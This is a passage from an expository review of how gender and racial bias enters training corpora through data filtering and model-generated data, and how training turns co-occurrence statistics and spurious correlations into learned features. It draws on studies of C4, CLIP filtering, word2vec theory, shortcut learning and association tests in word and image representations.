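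The 42 per cent figure depends on a classifier that often mislabels web pages. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues had three native speakers of African American English check C4 pages that the same classifier had selected. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45 per cent of the pages with the lowest classifier confidence, but in only 23 per cent of those with the highest. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The blocklist therefore removed a mixture of pages written in the dialect and pages about Black musicians, so the rate for the dialect alone could be higher or lower than 42 per cent. The direction of the effect still seems right, because Deas and colleagues also found that the blocklist reduced the frequency of every grammatical feature of the dialect they tracked, such as leaving out "is" in "he running".

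More recent corpora contain hardly any African American English either. Deas and colleagues examined twelve, and the classifier labelled 0.12 per cent of documents in Dolma, 0.03 per cent in FineWeb and 0.01 per cent in DCLM as African American English. They also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White Mainstream English. Genre may account for some of this, since most of the filters gave higher scores to African American English in transcripts of everyday conversation than in tweets or song lyrics.

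Whether a filter removes a larger share of mentions of women or of men depends on what it is designed to remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters. C4's blocklist removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men, and the other filters for harmful content mostly showed a smaller gap in the same direction. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed, so the gap partly reflects subject matter. Quality filters had the opposite effect. One that kept pages resembling those shared on Reddit removed 33 per cent of mentions of Western women and 45 per cent of mentions of Western men.

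Quality filters remove much more text than the harm filters that Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise, so they have more effect on the final balance. By Stranisci and Hardmeier's figures, the Reddit-based filter alone would raise women's share of all named mentions from 21 to 25 per cent, while the blocklist would hardly change it. The text that a quality filter keeps is not necessarily less hostile to women, since the Reddit-based filter kept about 69 per cent of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

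*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Within this sample, C4's blocklist flagged 61 per cent of sentences mentioning women and 47 per cent of those mentioning men. It flagged 77 per cent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. Because the sample excludes sentences that no filter flagged, these rates are higher than the chance that the blocklist would remove an ordinary sentence about any of these groups. Two students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged, which suggests that most of the deletions do little to make the text safer.

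### Filtering images

Captions on the web often have little to do with their pictures, so developers of image datasets filter out pairs that don't match. They usually run CLIP on every pair and keep those whose image and caption representations are most similar. This method was used for LAION-400M and for DataComp, a benchmark for building datasets. Hong and colleagues repeated DataComp's procedure on 12.8 million pairs and kept the top 30 per cent.

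The researchers ran a commercial face-analysis program on 100,000 of the images and studied the 11,000 or so in which it found exactly one face. Male faces outnumbered female ones by 42.1 per cent before this filtering and by 63.9 per cent after it. The share of images that passed was only 3.8 percentage points higher for male faces, but this widened the gap because most images of both kinds failed. Female faces passed more often than male ones among the youngest people, but less often above the age of 20.

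Asian faces passed the filter least often, followed by White, Latino and then Black faces, which passed most often. The filter therefore did not consistently remove minority faces at higher rates than White faces. Hong and colleagues grouped the faces by race using CLIP's representations and a set of reference photographs, so the groups reflect how CLIP represents race.

The patterns were clearer in captions. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the CLIP filter less often than those with other identity terms. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often if they also mentioned men, while the reverse was true for "queen" and "girl". CLIP may have learned associations that lead it to score pairs higher when they fit a stereotype, which could produce this pattern. Hong and colleagues caution that the raw data may also differ, for example if pictures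 of one group come from websites with more careful captions.

### Data from earlier models

Models can influence what later models learn by filtering their training data, as CLIP does, or by producing text and images that end up in it. The largest single source of text in C4 is Google's patent website, which offers machine translations of foreign patents. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English. Machine translation can introduce gender where the original had none. Turkish, for example, has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so an English translation usually has to choose. Dodge and colleagues did not measure this, but the effect in C4 is probably small because patents seldom discuss people. Translated news or biographies would be a more likely source of added gender.

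Social categories may also enter data through imitations of a dialect. Of the C4 pages in which Deas and colleagues' annotators recognised African American English, they thought 51 per cent were probably not written by native speakers, and most of those not by humans. Some of the other imitations came from corporate social media accounts, including one that told readers to "ball out by clicking the link". A language model trained on such pages learns a caricature of the dialect along with the dialect. However, the annotators were judging by appearance, and C4 dates from 2019, so the pages they took for machine-made could be spam or keyword lists rather than the output of language models.

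Models now also write image captions. Girrbach and colleagues used one to describe each of the nearly 200 million people they found in LAION-400M. The sample captions they print begin with phrases such as "a woman" and then describe hair and clothing. A model trained on these captions receives explicit gender words for many pictures whose original captions had none. The new captions also contain few crime-related words and are positive overall, so training on them might weaken associations with crime while making gender more prominent.

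The effect of generated images depends on whether the generator exaggerates what it learned. Suppose 80 per cent of the nurses in a dataset are women, and a generator trained on it draws women 90 per cent of the time. If its pictures make up half of the next dataset, the share of women rises to 85 per cent. A generator that kept to 80 per cent would leave the share unchanged. Girrbach and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between gender associations in LAION-400M and in Stable Diffusion. This fits either case, because a correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether one is more extreme.

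## How training turns these patterns into features

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each of which reduces its errors on some examples. A pattern in the data becomes a feature when computing it helps reduce those errors, and this can happen without any labels for gender or race. For example, computing whether a passage is about a woman helps a model predict missing words. Computing gender also helps a model recognise nurses in photographs if most nurses in its training data are women. Researchers can now calculate what a model learns, and in what order, for simplified versions of both cases.

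### A gender coordinate from word counts

Word2vec, a method from 2013, represents each word by a list of numbers called a word vector. It trains a small network to predict which words appear near which others, so it learns only from how often words occur together. For two words i and j, the relevant quantity is the ratio

M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding both words in the same short stretch of text, and P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of each word. The ratio is 1 if the words occur together as often as chance would produce, and higher if they do so more often.

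Take four words with invented ratios. Let M be 1.2 within the pair "she" and "nurse" and within the pair "he" and "engineer", counting each word with itself, and 0.8 for every other combination. The natural logarithms of these ratios are:

| | she | nurse | he | engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.182 | 0.182 | −0.223 | −0.223 |
| nurse | 0.182 | 0.182 | −0.223 | −0.223 |
| he | −0.223 | −0.223 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
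| engineer | −0.223 | −0.223 | 0.182 | 0.182 |

An eigenvector of such a table, or matrix, is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which every number in the list is multiplied. Here, (1, 1, −1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.81, because the rows for "she" and "nurse" each give 0.182 + 0.182 + 0.223 + 0.223 = 0.81 and the other two rows give −0.81. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) has an eigenvalue of only −0.08, and the remaining two eigenvalues are zero, so a single pattern accounts for almost the whole table.

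Word vectors have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, so they can store only the strongest patterns. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that models like word2vec learn the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The matrix in that proof has entries 2(M − 1)/(M + 1), which differ from the logarithm of the ratio M by less than 0.001 when M is 1.2 or 0.8. A word's coordinate is its entry in the unit-length eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. Counts alone therefore give the occupations a gender coordinate, which is ½ × √0.81 = 0.45 for "nurse", the same as for "she", and −0.45 for "engineer", the same as for "he".

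A word's coordinate can also fall in between. Suppose a fifth word, "teacher", has a ratio of 1.05 with "she" and "nurse" and 0.95 with "he" and "engineer". Its coordinate on the same eigenvector is about 0.11, a quarter of the value for "nurse". This fits the link Girrbach and colleagues found between the captions in LAION-400M and CLIP's gender associations.

### Why each attribute gets its own direction

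Real vocabularies mix gender with many other distinctions. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain why training can nevertheless separate them. In their model, a word is a bundle of attributes with two values each, such as feminine or masculine, royal or not royal, noun or adjective. Each attribute contributes a factor to M, which depends only on the two words' values for that attribute. For gender, the factors form a 2×2 matrix:

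| | Feminine | Masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 1 + s | 1 − qs |
| Masculine | 1 − qs | 1 + q²s |

Here s is the strength of the attribute's effect on neighbouring words, from 0 to 1, and q = p/(1 − p), where p is the share of feminine words in the text, at most a half. With equal shares, q = 1, and s = 0.2 gives the example's factors of 1.2 and 0.8. If feminine words are a third of the text and s is unchanged, q is 0.5 and the factors become 1.2 for two feminine words, 0.9 for a mixed pair and 1.05 for two masculine words. The rarer value therefore has a larger effect on the ratios, which may matter for web text that mentions far more men than women.

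The main assumption is that the attributes act independently, so M is the product of their factors. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, with one term for each attribute. When q = 1, the term for attribute k is

δₖ + γₖ aᵢ aⱼ, with γₖ = ½ ln((1 + sₖ)/(1 − sₖ))

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the two words' values for the attribute, written as +1 or −1. Apart from the constant δₖ, the term is built entirely from one list, the list of every word's value for that attribute. If each combination of attributes occurs in exactly one word, the lists for different attributes are at right angles to each other. Each list is then an eigenvector of the whole matrix, with an eigenvalue of γₖ times the number of words. In the example, γ is 0.203 and there are four words, which again gives 0.81.

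A word's coordinates are therefore its attributes, each multiplied by a constant, so adding and subtracting vectors adds and subtracts attributes. "King" is masculine and royal, "man" is masculine and not royal, and "woman" is feminine and not royal. In king − man + woman, the two masculine values cancel and so do the two non-royal values, which leaves feminine and royal, the attributes of "queen". The match is exact in the model but approximate in real text, so researchers check whether "queen" is the closest word to the result.

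The same arithmetic produces stereotypes. Suppose a second attribute with s = 0.5 separates pronouns from occupations in the four-word example. Each word then has two coordinates, one for gender and one for this attribute:

| | Gender | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| she | 0.45 | −0.74 |
| he | −0.45 | −0.74 |
| nurse | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| engineer | −0.45 | 0.74 |

Now engineer − he + she gives (0.45, 0.74), which is "nurse". Nothing in the counts distinguishes "queen", which is feminine by definition, from "nurse", which is feminine here only because of who has the job or how people write about it.

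*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) had already proved that an analogy holds exactly under certain conditions on word counts, but it assumed that the vectors reproduce the whole matrix. Korchinski and colleagues also explain shorter vectors. Attributes with the largest eigenvalues enter first, so an analogy becomes possible once the vectors are long enough to include the attributes involved. Their model also explains why logarithms of the ratios work better than the ratios themselves. The matrix of ratios has extra eigenvectors for combinations of attributes, such as "feminine and royal, or masculine and not royal", and these disturb the arithmetic. Logarithms did consistently better on a benchmark of 19,544 analogies, using counts from Wikipedia.

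No language has a word for every combination of attributes. To check whether this matters, Korchinski and colleagues simulated a vocabulary with twelve attributes, kept a random 15 per cent of the words, which discarded more than 97 per cent of the matrix, and added noise. The analogies still worked very well. But random deletion is a favourable test. If most feminine words in a language are also words about the home, an eigenvector can mix the two attributes, and a direction that researchers label "gender" may also contain domesticity.

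### Deleting the pairs that display the contrast

The gender direction does not seem to depend on sentences that mention both sexes. In 2020, Hsiao-Yu Chiang, Jose Camacho-Collados and Zachary Pardos removed all sentences that contained both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen", and the analogies still held.

The four-word table shows how this can happen. If the entry for "she" with "he" and the entry for "nurse" with "engineer" are set to 0, the value for chance, the list (1, 1, −1, −1) is still an eigenvector. Multiplying the row for "she" by the list now gives 0.182 + 0.182 + 0 + 0.223 = 0.59, and the other rows give 0.59 or −0.59, matching the signs in the list. The eigenvalue falls from 0.81 to 0.59 but is still the largest, since the next is 0.22. The pattern remains because "she" still differs from "he" in how often it occurs with "nurse" and "engineer".

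Deleting the word pairs that differ only in gender has a negligible effect when the vocabulary is large. With eight attributes, there are 256 words and 65,536 entries in the matrix. Each word has one counterpart that differs only in gender, so deleting these pairs changes just 256 entries. Korchinski and colleagues show that the eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words, while the change from deleting the pairs grows at most in proportion to its square root. When they removed the matching pairs from the Wikipedia counts, accuracy on the analogies hardly fell.

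Karkada and colleagues found the same robustness in the names of the months, which word vectors arrange in a circle. The circle remained after they deleted every count of two month names occurring together. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and a handful of highly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough.

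Gender is probably encoded at least as redundantly, since names, clothes, family words and occupations all carry information about it. So filtering out sentences that explicitly compare women and men would do little to prevent a model from learning a gender direction. Preventing that would require changing the counts of a large part of the vocabulary.

### From word vectors to language models

Large language models represent a word differently depending on its context, but several recent results suggest that word counts still shape much of what they learn. Karkada and colleagues extended the theory to attributes that vary continuously. If the chance of two words occurring together depends only on the distance between the times or places they name, the eigenvectors are waves, which produce a circle for months and a curved line for years. Text-embedding models and large language models showed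 the predicted shapes. An attribute such as age might therefore appear as a curve instead of two opposite sides.

Categories that contain narrower ones follow a different pattern. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) assume that words occur together more often the closer they are in a tree of concepts. They prove that the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues then separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and that those with smaller eigenvalues separate finer branches, such as birds and fish. They found this order in word2vec and in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. Words for ethnic groups form something like a tree, with "Korean" and "Filipino" under "Asian". Nava and Wyart did not test such words, but if the result carries over, vectors with few dimensions would keep the broad categories and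 lose distinctions within them.

Language models learn by predicting the next word, a different task from word2vec's. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, show that this task also amounts to breaking down a matrix, which records which words ever follow which contexts. Its strongest patterns correspond to concepts, and the model learns stronger patterns sooner. They give male and female as an example of a contrast a model could learn this way. But their matrix records only whether a word ever follows a context, not how often. If both "he" and "she" ever follow "the nurse said that", they get the same entry for that context, even if "she" follows it nine times out of ten. The theory therefore applies better to distinctions that grammar or meaning enforces than to stereotypes, which are mostly differences in frequency.

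*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) comes closer to the transformer architecture that current language models use. It expresses a transformer's weights as combinations of simple statistics of the training text, such as which word follows which and which words are interchangeable. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) adds that transformers represent independent factors in the data at right angles to each other, much as the attribute model predicts. When the factors are not independent, the networks first learn an approximation that treats them as independent, and correct it only slowly. If this applies to data about people, a model might learn gender and occupation as separate features before it learns how they interact.

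The most direct evidence about gender comes from a small model. *The Birth of Bias* (Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) followed a recurrent network, an older type of language model, through every step of its training on English Wikipedia. The network's representation of gender went through distinct phases and became increasingly concentrated in the input embeddings, the vectors that stand for words before the network combines them. Correcting these vectors reduced gender bias in a later task, judging how similar two sentences are. The network also represented female and male gender asymmetrically. Unequal frequencies could cause this, as the factor q does in the attribute model, but nobody has tested that explanation.

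A single gender direction is useful only if it stays the same from one context to another. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how closely two such differences line up during training, for instance king − queen and man − woman. They measure this with the cosine of the angle between the differences, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. For a two-layer linear network, the final value is

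α = (1 − √(νₓ ν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓ ν_y))

where νₓ compares two parts of the inputs: the part of the contrast that reverses between contexts and the part that stays the same. The ratio ν_y does so for the outputs that the network has to produce. If both are 0.25, α is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. If either is 0, the directions end up parallel.

A probe fitted in one context makes more errors in another as α falls. A gender probe trained on royal titles might therefore work poorly on occupations even though the model encodes gender in both. In many cases α peaks during training and then declines, so longer training can make a direction less consistent. Yang, Saxe and Latham checked parts of their theory in current models. In Gemma 4, for example, they studied translation with pairs such as "man" and "hombre". Removing one non-linear step from the network, as the theory recommends, made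 the directions more consistent for all 18 language pairs but improved probes by only about one percentage point on average. They used gender to explain the idea and did not measure it.

### Learning a group attribute to perform a task

A model can also learn a group attribute because it helps with a labelled task. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) gives the example of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which hair colour is correlated with gender, so a classifier may use gender to decide whether someone is blond. Researchers call such an attribute spurious because it predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. They call the feature that defines the label the core feature.

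Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, calculate how fast a two-layer network picks up each kind of feature at the start of training. Suppose a network learns to recognise nurses from 1,000 photographs:

| | Nurses | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 450 | 150 |
| Men | 50 | 350 |

The uniform is the core feature and appears in all 500 pictures of nurses and in none of the others. In the first steps of training, a feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to

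(strength)² × (number of nurses with it − number of others with it) / 1,000

where strength means how much of the input the feature changes. For the uniform, the second factor is 0.5. For being a woman it is (450 − 150)/1,000 = 0.3, and for being a man it is −0.3.

If both features have a strength of 1, the model learns the uniform faster than gender. Pictures of female nurses move towards the right answer at a rate of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and pictures of male nurses at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The model learns to recognise the men four times more slowly, although the uniform is the same. If gender is the stronger feature, with a squared strength of 2, the rates become 1.1 for women and −0.1 for men. Training now makes the model worse at recognising male nurses than it was at the start. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves the same effect in a similar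 model, where errors at first fall for the majority and rise for the minority if the spurious signal is stronger.

The network may later ignore the core feature almost completely. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues define a feature's noisiness as its random variation divided by its strength. If the spurious feature is a tenth as noisy as the core feature, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to the output for members of the majority, on a scale where the correct answers are 1 and −1, and the spurious feature supplies nearly all the rest. This result holds only when the minority is a very small share of the data, so it would not apply to the example, where a fifth of the pictures go against the pattern.

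Experiments support the general tendency. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues trained a small image network on handwritten digits in which most examples of a digit shared a colour. For the first two passes through the data, the network's output depended almost entirely on colour. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites work by Hall and colleagues suggesting that models rely on a correlated group attribute when group membership is easier to identify than the class. The model's predictions can then show a stronger correlation between group and class than its training data does.

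### Bias that changes direction during training

A feature that a model learns early may not last. In *Bias in Motion* (2024), Jain, Nobahari and colleagues worked out the full course of training for a linear classifier trained on data from two groups, one point at a time. Each group is a cloud of points with its own centre, spread, share of the data and labelling rule.

They first gave both groups the same rule and arranged the data so that a spurious feature, the difference between the groups' centres, classified 90 per cent of the points correctly. The classifier aligned with this difference first, then stopped using it and learned the true rule. The time needed to learn the spurious feature is proportional to 1/(v + Δ), where v measures the distance between the centres and Δ measures the spread of the points around them. The time needed to learn the true rule is proportional to 1/Δ. With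 v = 16 and Δ = 0.1, the classifier learns the spurious feature about 160 times faster than the true rule. If training stopped early, the model would still rely on the spurious feature.

When the groups' rules differ slightly, one classifier cannot serve both perfectly. Jain and colleagues define bias as the difference between the two groups' errors and find that it can change direction twice:

- At first, the classifier does better on the group with more data, less spread and more uneven labels, since guessing that group's most common label already works fairly well.
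- Next, it improves faster on the group with more spread, because those points are larger and change the weights more.
- In the end, it does better on the group for which the share of the data times the square root of the spread is greater.

In one example, group A supplies 75 per cent of the data with a spread of 0.1, and group B supplies 25 per cent with a spread of 0.5. Group A has the lower error at first, then group B, and finally group A again, because 0.75 × √0.1 = 0.24 is greater than 0.25 × √0.5 = 0.18.

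They reproduced these reversals in small two-layer networks trained on real images. They divided the object classes in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, into a bright group and a darker one, with brightness standing in for spread. The bright group made up only a fifth of the images but had the lower error at first. Later in training, the darker group had the lower error. The groups' shares of the data made almost no difference until late in training.

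An audit of one version of a model may therefore not hold for a version trained longer on the same data. Some methods try to find disadvantaged groups without group labels. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, for instance, identify minority examples from the model's output early in training and then give them more weight. Jain and colleagues warn that such methods may misjudge which examples need more weight, because the group that lags early may be ahead at the end.

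Making all groups in a dataset the same size doesn't guarantee equal errors, even when no attribute is spuriously correlated with the label. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) shows that training one model on several groups together can produce larger differences in error between the groups than training a separate model for each, simply because the groups' data have different distributions.

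### When the shortcut holds back the real feature

In Jain and colleagues' model, the true rule is a weighted sum of the inputs, which a linear classifier can learn easily. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a harder rule in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. All inputs are 1 or −1, and the label is 1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they match. Neither of these two inputs is correlated with the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. A third input, the shortcut, equals the label in most examples, and λ is the share of examples where it doesn't. The remaining inputs are noise.

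A two-layer network provably learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Early in training, the real feature grows at a similar percentage rate but starts roughly √d times smaller, where d is the number of inputs. The network soon uses the shortcut to classify most examples correctly and with confidence. These examples then produce hardly any error, so they stop changing the weights, and too few exceptions remain for the network to learn the real rule. Accuracy approaches 100 per cent on the majority, but on the exceptions it approaches 0, which is worse than guessing. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the real rule in the absence of the shortcut.

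The proof assumes that exceptions are very rare, with λ far below 1/log d, so their share approaches zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar also simulated cases with more exceptions. With 100 inputs and 10 per cent exceptions, the shortcut still greatly suppressed the real feature. With a larger share, some of the network's units eventually learned the real rule while others kept the shortcut, and the network became accurate on both groups. A probe could therefore find the spurious attribute in a network even after it stops causing errors.

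For a single idealised unit, they also derive the rate at which the real feature grows once the shortcut is in place:

R = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

The rate is 0.40 with 10 per cent exceptions and 0.09 with 1 per cent, so the real feature takes more than four times as long to grow by the same factor in the 1 per cent case. In the nurse example, the exceptions are pictures of male nurses and of women in other jobs. Adding such pictures would help far more when there are few of them than when there are many.

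Noise in the data can also make a network rely on a shortcut for longer. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes networks trained on coloured digits that learn the colour quickly and the digit later, but it finds that randomness can keep the colour dominant. Data about people often has wrong or inconsistent labels, so simulations with clean data may make shortcuts look more temporary than they are.

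### What the theories leave out

The proofs about word counts assume that each word has one meaning. Korchinski and colleagues mention "bank" as an exception. "Black" and "white" are also exceptions because they name both colours and racial groups, and a count of either word combines the two uses. A language model can tell the uses apart from context, but the theory does not cover how. Korchinski and colleagues say their model extends easily to attributes with more than two values, which would be necessary for race. The extended model would still treat those values as fixed, although writers in different periods and countries divide people into racial groups differently.

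Researchers are also uncertain how much of a large model's structure comes from word counts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which reviews research on whether models represent concepts as directions, lists this among its open problems. How often words occur together may not be the only reason directions form, and the evidence in large models may reflect correlation rather than cause. Existing theory mainly explains directions in a network's last layer, but experiments find them more clearly in the middle layers. The deletion experiments are stronger evidence because they change the counts, but they used word vectors rather than large models.

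The theories of shortcuts are based on linear classifiers and two-layer networks, and their group attributes are mostly colours, brightness or artificial clouds of points. Jain and colleagues added experiments on CelebA and again found biases that reversed during training. None of this work tests a racial category. The theories' predictions for race depend on whether a network can compute race more easily than the label it is trained to predict, which has to be measured for each kind of data. Glocker and colleagues' probe of an untrained network offers a hint for chest X-rays, but determining whether race is the easier feature would require comparing the probe's scores for race with how well the same untrained network predicts disease.

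## Gender and race in word vectors and image representations

In 2016, researchers found a gender coordinate in ordinary word vectors, of the kind that theories of word counts later explained. Researchers have since run similar tests on image models and text-image models. These tests can show that a representation distinguishes two groups or that it links one of them with something else, and the two findings need different evidence. A representation distinguishes two groups if, for example, women's names lie in a different region from men's. It links a group with something else if that group's names lie closer to pleasant words, or to words about careers, than the other group's names do. A model could separate women's names from men's perfectly while placing both equally close to pleasant words.

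### The gender direction in word vectors

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on a large collection of Google News articles. For each of ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", they subtracted one word's vector from the other's. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because words like "man" have several meanings, but a single principal component accounted for most of their variation, and the researchers used it as the gender direction.

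They also placed occupations along the line from "she" to "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were closest to "she", while maestro, skipper and philosopher were among the closest to "he". These positions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with American crowd workers' judgments of how stereotyped each occupation was. They also correlated strongly, at 0.81, with the positions in GloVe vectors, which were trained on web pages using a different method.

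"Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because people often leave unsaid what they take for granted. Counting these phrases would therefore link "nurse" more strongly to "male", but the vector for "nurse" is closer to "female" because it reflects all the words that occur near "nurse".

Gender makes up only a small part of most occupation vectors. The absolute cosine between an occupation's vector and the gender direction averaged 0.08 over 327 occupations. Random vectors with 300 entries would average about 0.05.

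The best-known result is the analogy in the title. To find such analogies, Bolukbasi and colleagues searched for pairs of words x and y with a high score:

score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if x and y are at most 1 apart, otherwise 0

Ten crowd workers judged each of 150 word pairs. At least half of the workers rated 72 pairs as appropriate to gender, such as queen and king, and 29 as stereotyped, such as nurse and surgeon.

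Analogy tests can exaggerate the effect because the usual software never returns a word from the question, as Malvina Nissim and colleagues later objected. Suppose that "man" is (−0.15, 0), "woman" is (0.15, 0), "doctor" is (0, 1) and "nurse" is (0.2, 1.5). Then doctor − man + woman gives (0.3, 1). The closest word is "doctor", at a distance of 0.3, and "nurse" is 0.51 away. The software returns "nurse" only because it excludes "doctor". The score above similarly requires x and y to be different words. The objection doesn't affect the positions of occupations along the gender direction, which don't depend on any such rule.

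### The word association test

In the Implicit Association Test, psychologists measure how quickly people sort words into paired categories, such as flowers with pleasant things. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted the test to word vectors by replacing reaction times with cosines. *Science* published a revised version in 2017. Each word w gets a score

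s(w) = average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words

and the effect size for two groups of words, X and Y, is

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s over both groups)

Suppose one of the two names in group X has an average cosine of 0.28 with the pleasant words and 0.18 with the unpleasant ones, so its score is 0.10. The other name in group X scores 0.06, and the two names in group Y score 0.02 and −0.02. The group averages are 0.08 and 0, and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.0447, so d is 0.08/0.0447 = 1.79, out of a maximum of 2. Dividing all four scores by ten would leave d unchanged. A high d therefore means that the groups separate consistently, but the differences in similarity may still be tiny.

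The formula also shows how distinguishing groups differs from linking them with pleasantness. If all vectors have length 1, the numerator of d equals

(mean of X − mean of Y) · (mean of pleasant words − mean of unpleasant words)

A probe could tell the groups apart using the mean-difference direction, which is the mean of X minus the mean of Y. But d is zero if this direction is at right angles to the difference between pleasant and unpleasant words, no matter how far apart the two means are.

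Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested word associations in GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. Flower names were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insect names were (effect size d = 1.50). Names common among European Americans were also more strongly associated with pleasant words than names common among African Americans (d = 1.41). They repeated the test with names from a field experiment in which applicants with European American names received 50 per cent more interview offers for identical résumés. For those names, d was 1.50 or 1.28, depending on the list of pleasant words.

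Their gender tests measured associations with topics instead of pleasantness. Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words (d = 1.81), while male terms were closer to science and female terms to the arts (d = 1.24). *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) confirmed the racial difference in pleasantness but found no clear difference in pleasantness between men's and women's names.

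Although both use the symbol d, these effect sizes are not comparable with those from the human test, because that test samples people and the word test samples words. Names are also imperfect markers of race because they can suggest age or class.

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), Marc-Etienne Brunet and colleagues traced association scores back to particular documents in the training text. They defined a document's contribution as the change in the score when that document is left out. Retraining the vectors without each document in turn would take too long, so they used influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the data shifts the trained vectors. The estimates were accurate for articles from Wikipedia and the New York Times, so the method can identify the documents whose removal would lower a score most. Removing documents may change a link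 between a few dozen words more easily than it changes the gender direction, which depends on much of the vocabulary.

### A century of word vectors and the census

Word vectors also reflect the gender makeup of occupations. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the gender association of 50 occupation words and the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States.

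Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, extended the comparison over time. They averaged the vectors of words for women, did the same for men, and measured how much closer each occupation's vector was to one average than to the other. In the Google News vectors, this score and the proportion of women in an occupation (on a logarithmic scale) shared 46 per cent of their variation. The earlier study's correlation of 0.90 corresponds to 81 per cent, but the two studies used different vectors, occupations and measures.

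To study the past, Garg and colleagues used nine sets of word vectors, each trained on American texts from one decade between 1910 and 1990. Gender scores from the vectors had a similar relationship with census figures throughout, with a score of −0.05 corresponding to a workforce of about 12 per cent women. On average, the vectors for occupations were closer to those for men, but the gap narrowed from the 1950s to the 1990s as more women entered these occupations.

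The vectors seem to match gender stereotypes about occupations more closely than they match the proportion of women employed in them. Among occupations with crowd ratings of stereotypes, the ratings explained 66 per cent of the variation in the vector scores, while the proportion of women explained 41 per cent. When Garg and colleagues included both in one regression, only the ratings remained significant. A model trained on such text may therefore learn exaggerated differences between women's and men's jobs, even if the text contains no false statements about employment.

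The study used surnames to represent ethnic groups. Occupations' scores were related to their census shares of Hispanic workers and, less clearly, of Asian workers. But surnames can also be ordinary words. "Smith" was the occupation closest to White surnames, probably because Smith is one of them.

### Images without labels

In the early 1990s, long before modern neural networks, Alice O'Toole and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the pixel values of face photographs and found that some of the leading components tracked sex and race. Their results showed that the groups could be distinguished in such images, but not that the images linked any group with anything good or bad.

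In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2021) used the association test to look for such links in two models trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs without their labels. iGPT learned to predict the next pixel of small images, and SimCLRv2 learned to match altered versions of the same image.

Where a psychological test already used pictures, Steed and Caliskan mostly kept them. Otherwise they searched for the test's words on Google, usually picking photographs of one person or object against a plain background. Babies, rainbows and sunsets represented pleasantness, while coffins, jails and vomit represented unpleasantness. The table lists seven of their fifteen tests. A positive d matches the human bias, and an asterisk marks results that would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

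| Groups compared | Possible link | Images per group | d in iGPT | d in SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 | 1.69* |
| Men / women | Career / family | 40 | 0.62* | 0.74* |
| Men / women | Science / liberal arts | 40 | 0.44* | −0.10 |
| White / Black people | Tools / weapons | 6 | 0.86 | 1.38* |
| Lighter / darker skin | Pleasant / unpleasant | 7 | 1.26* | −0.19 |
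| White / Black people | Pleasant / unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 | −0.57 |
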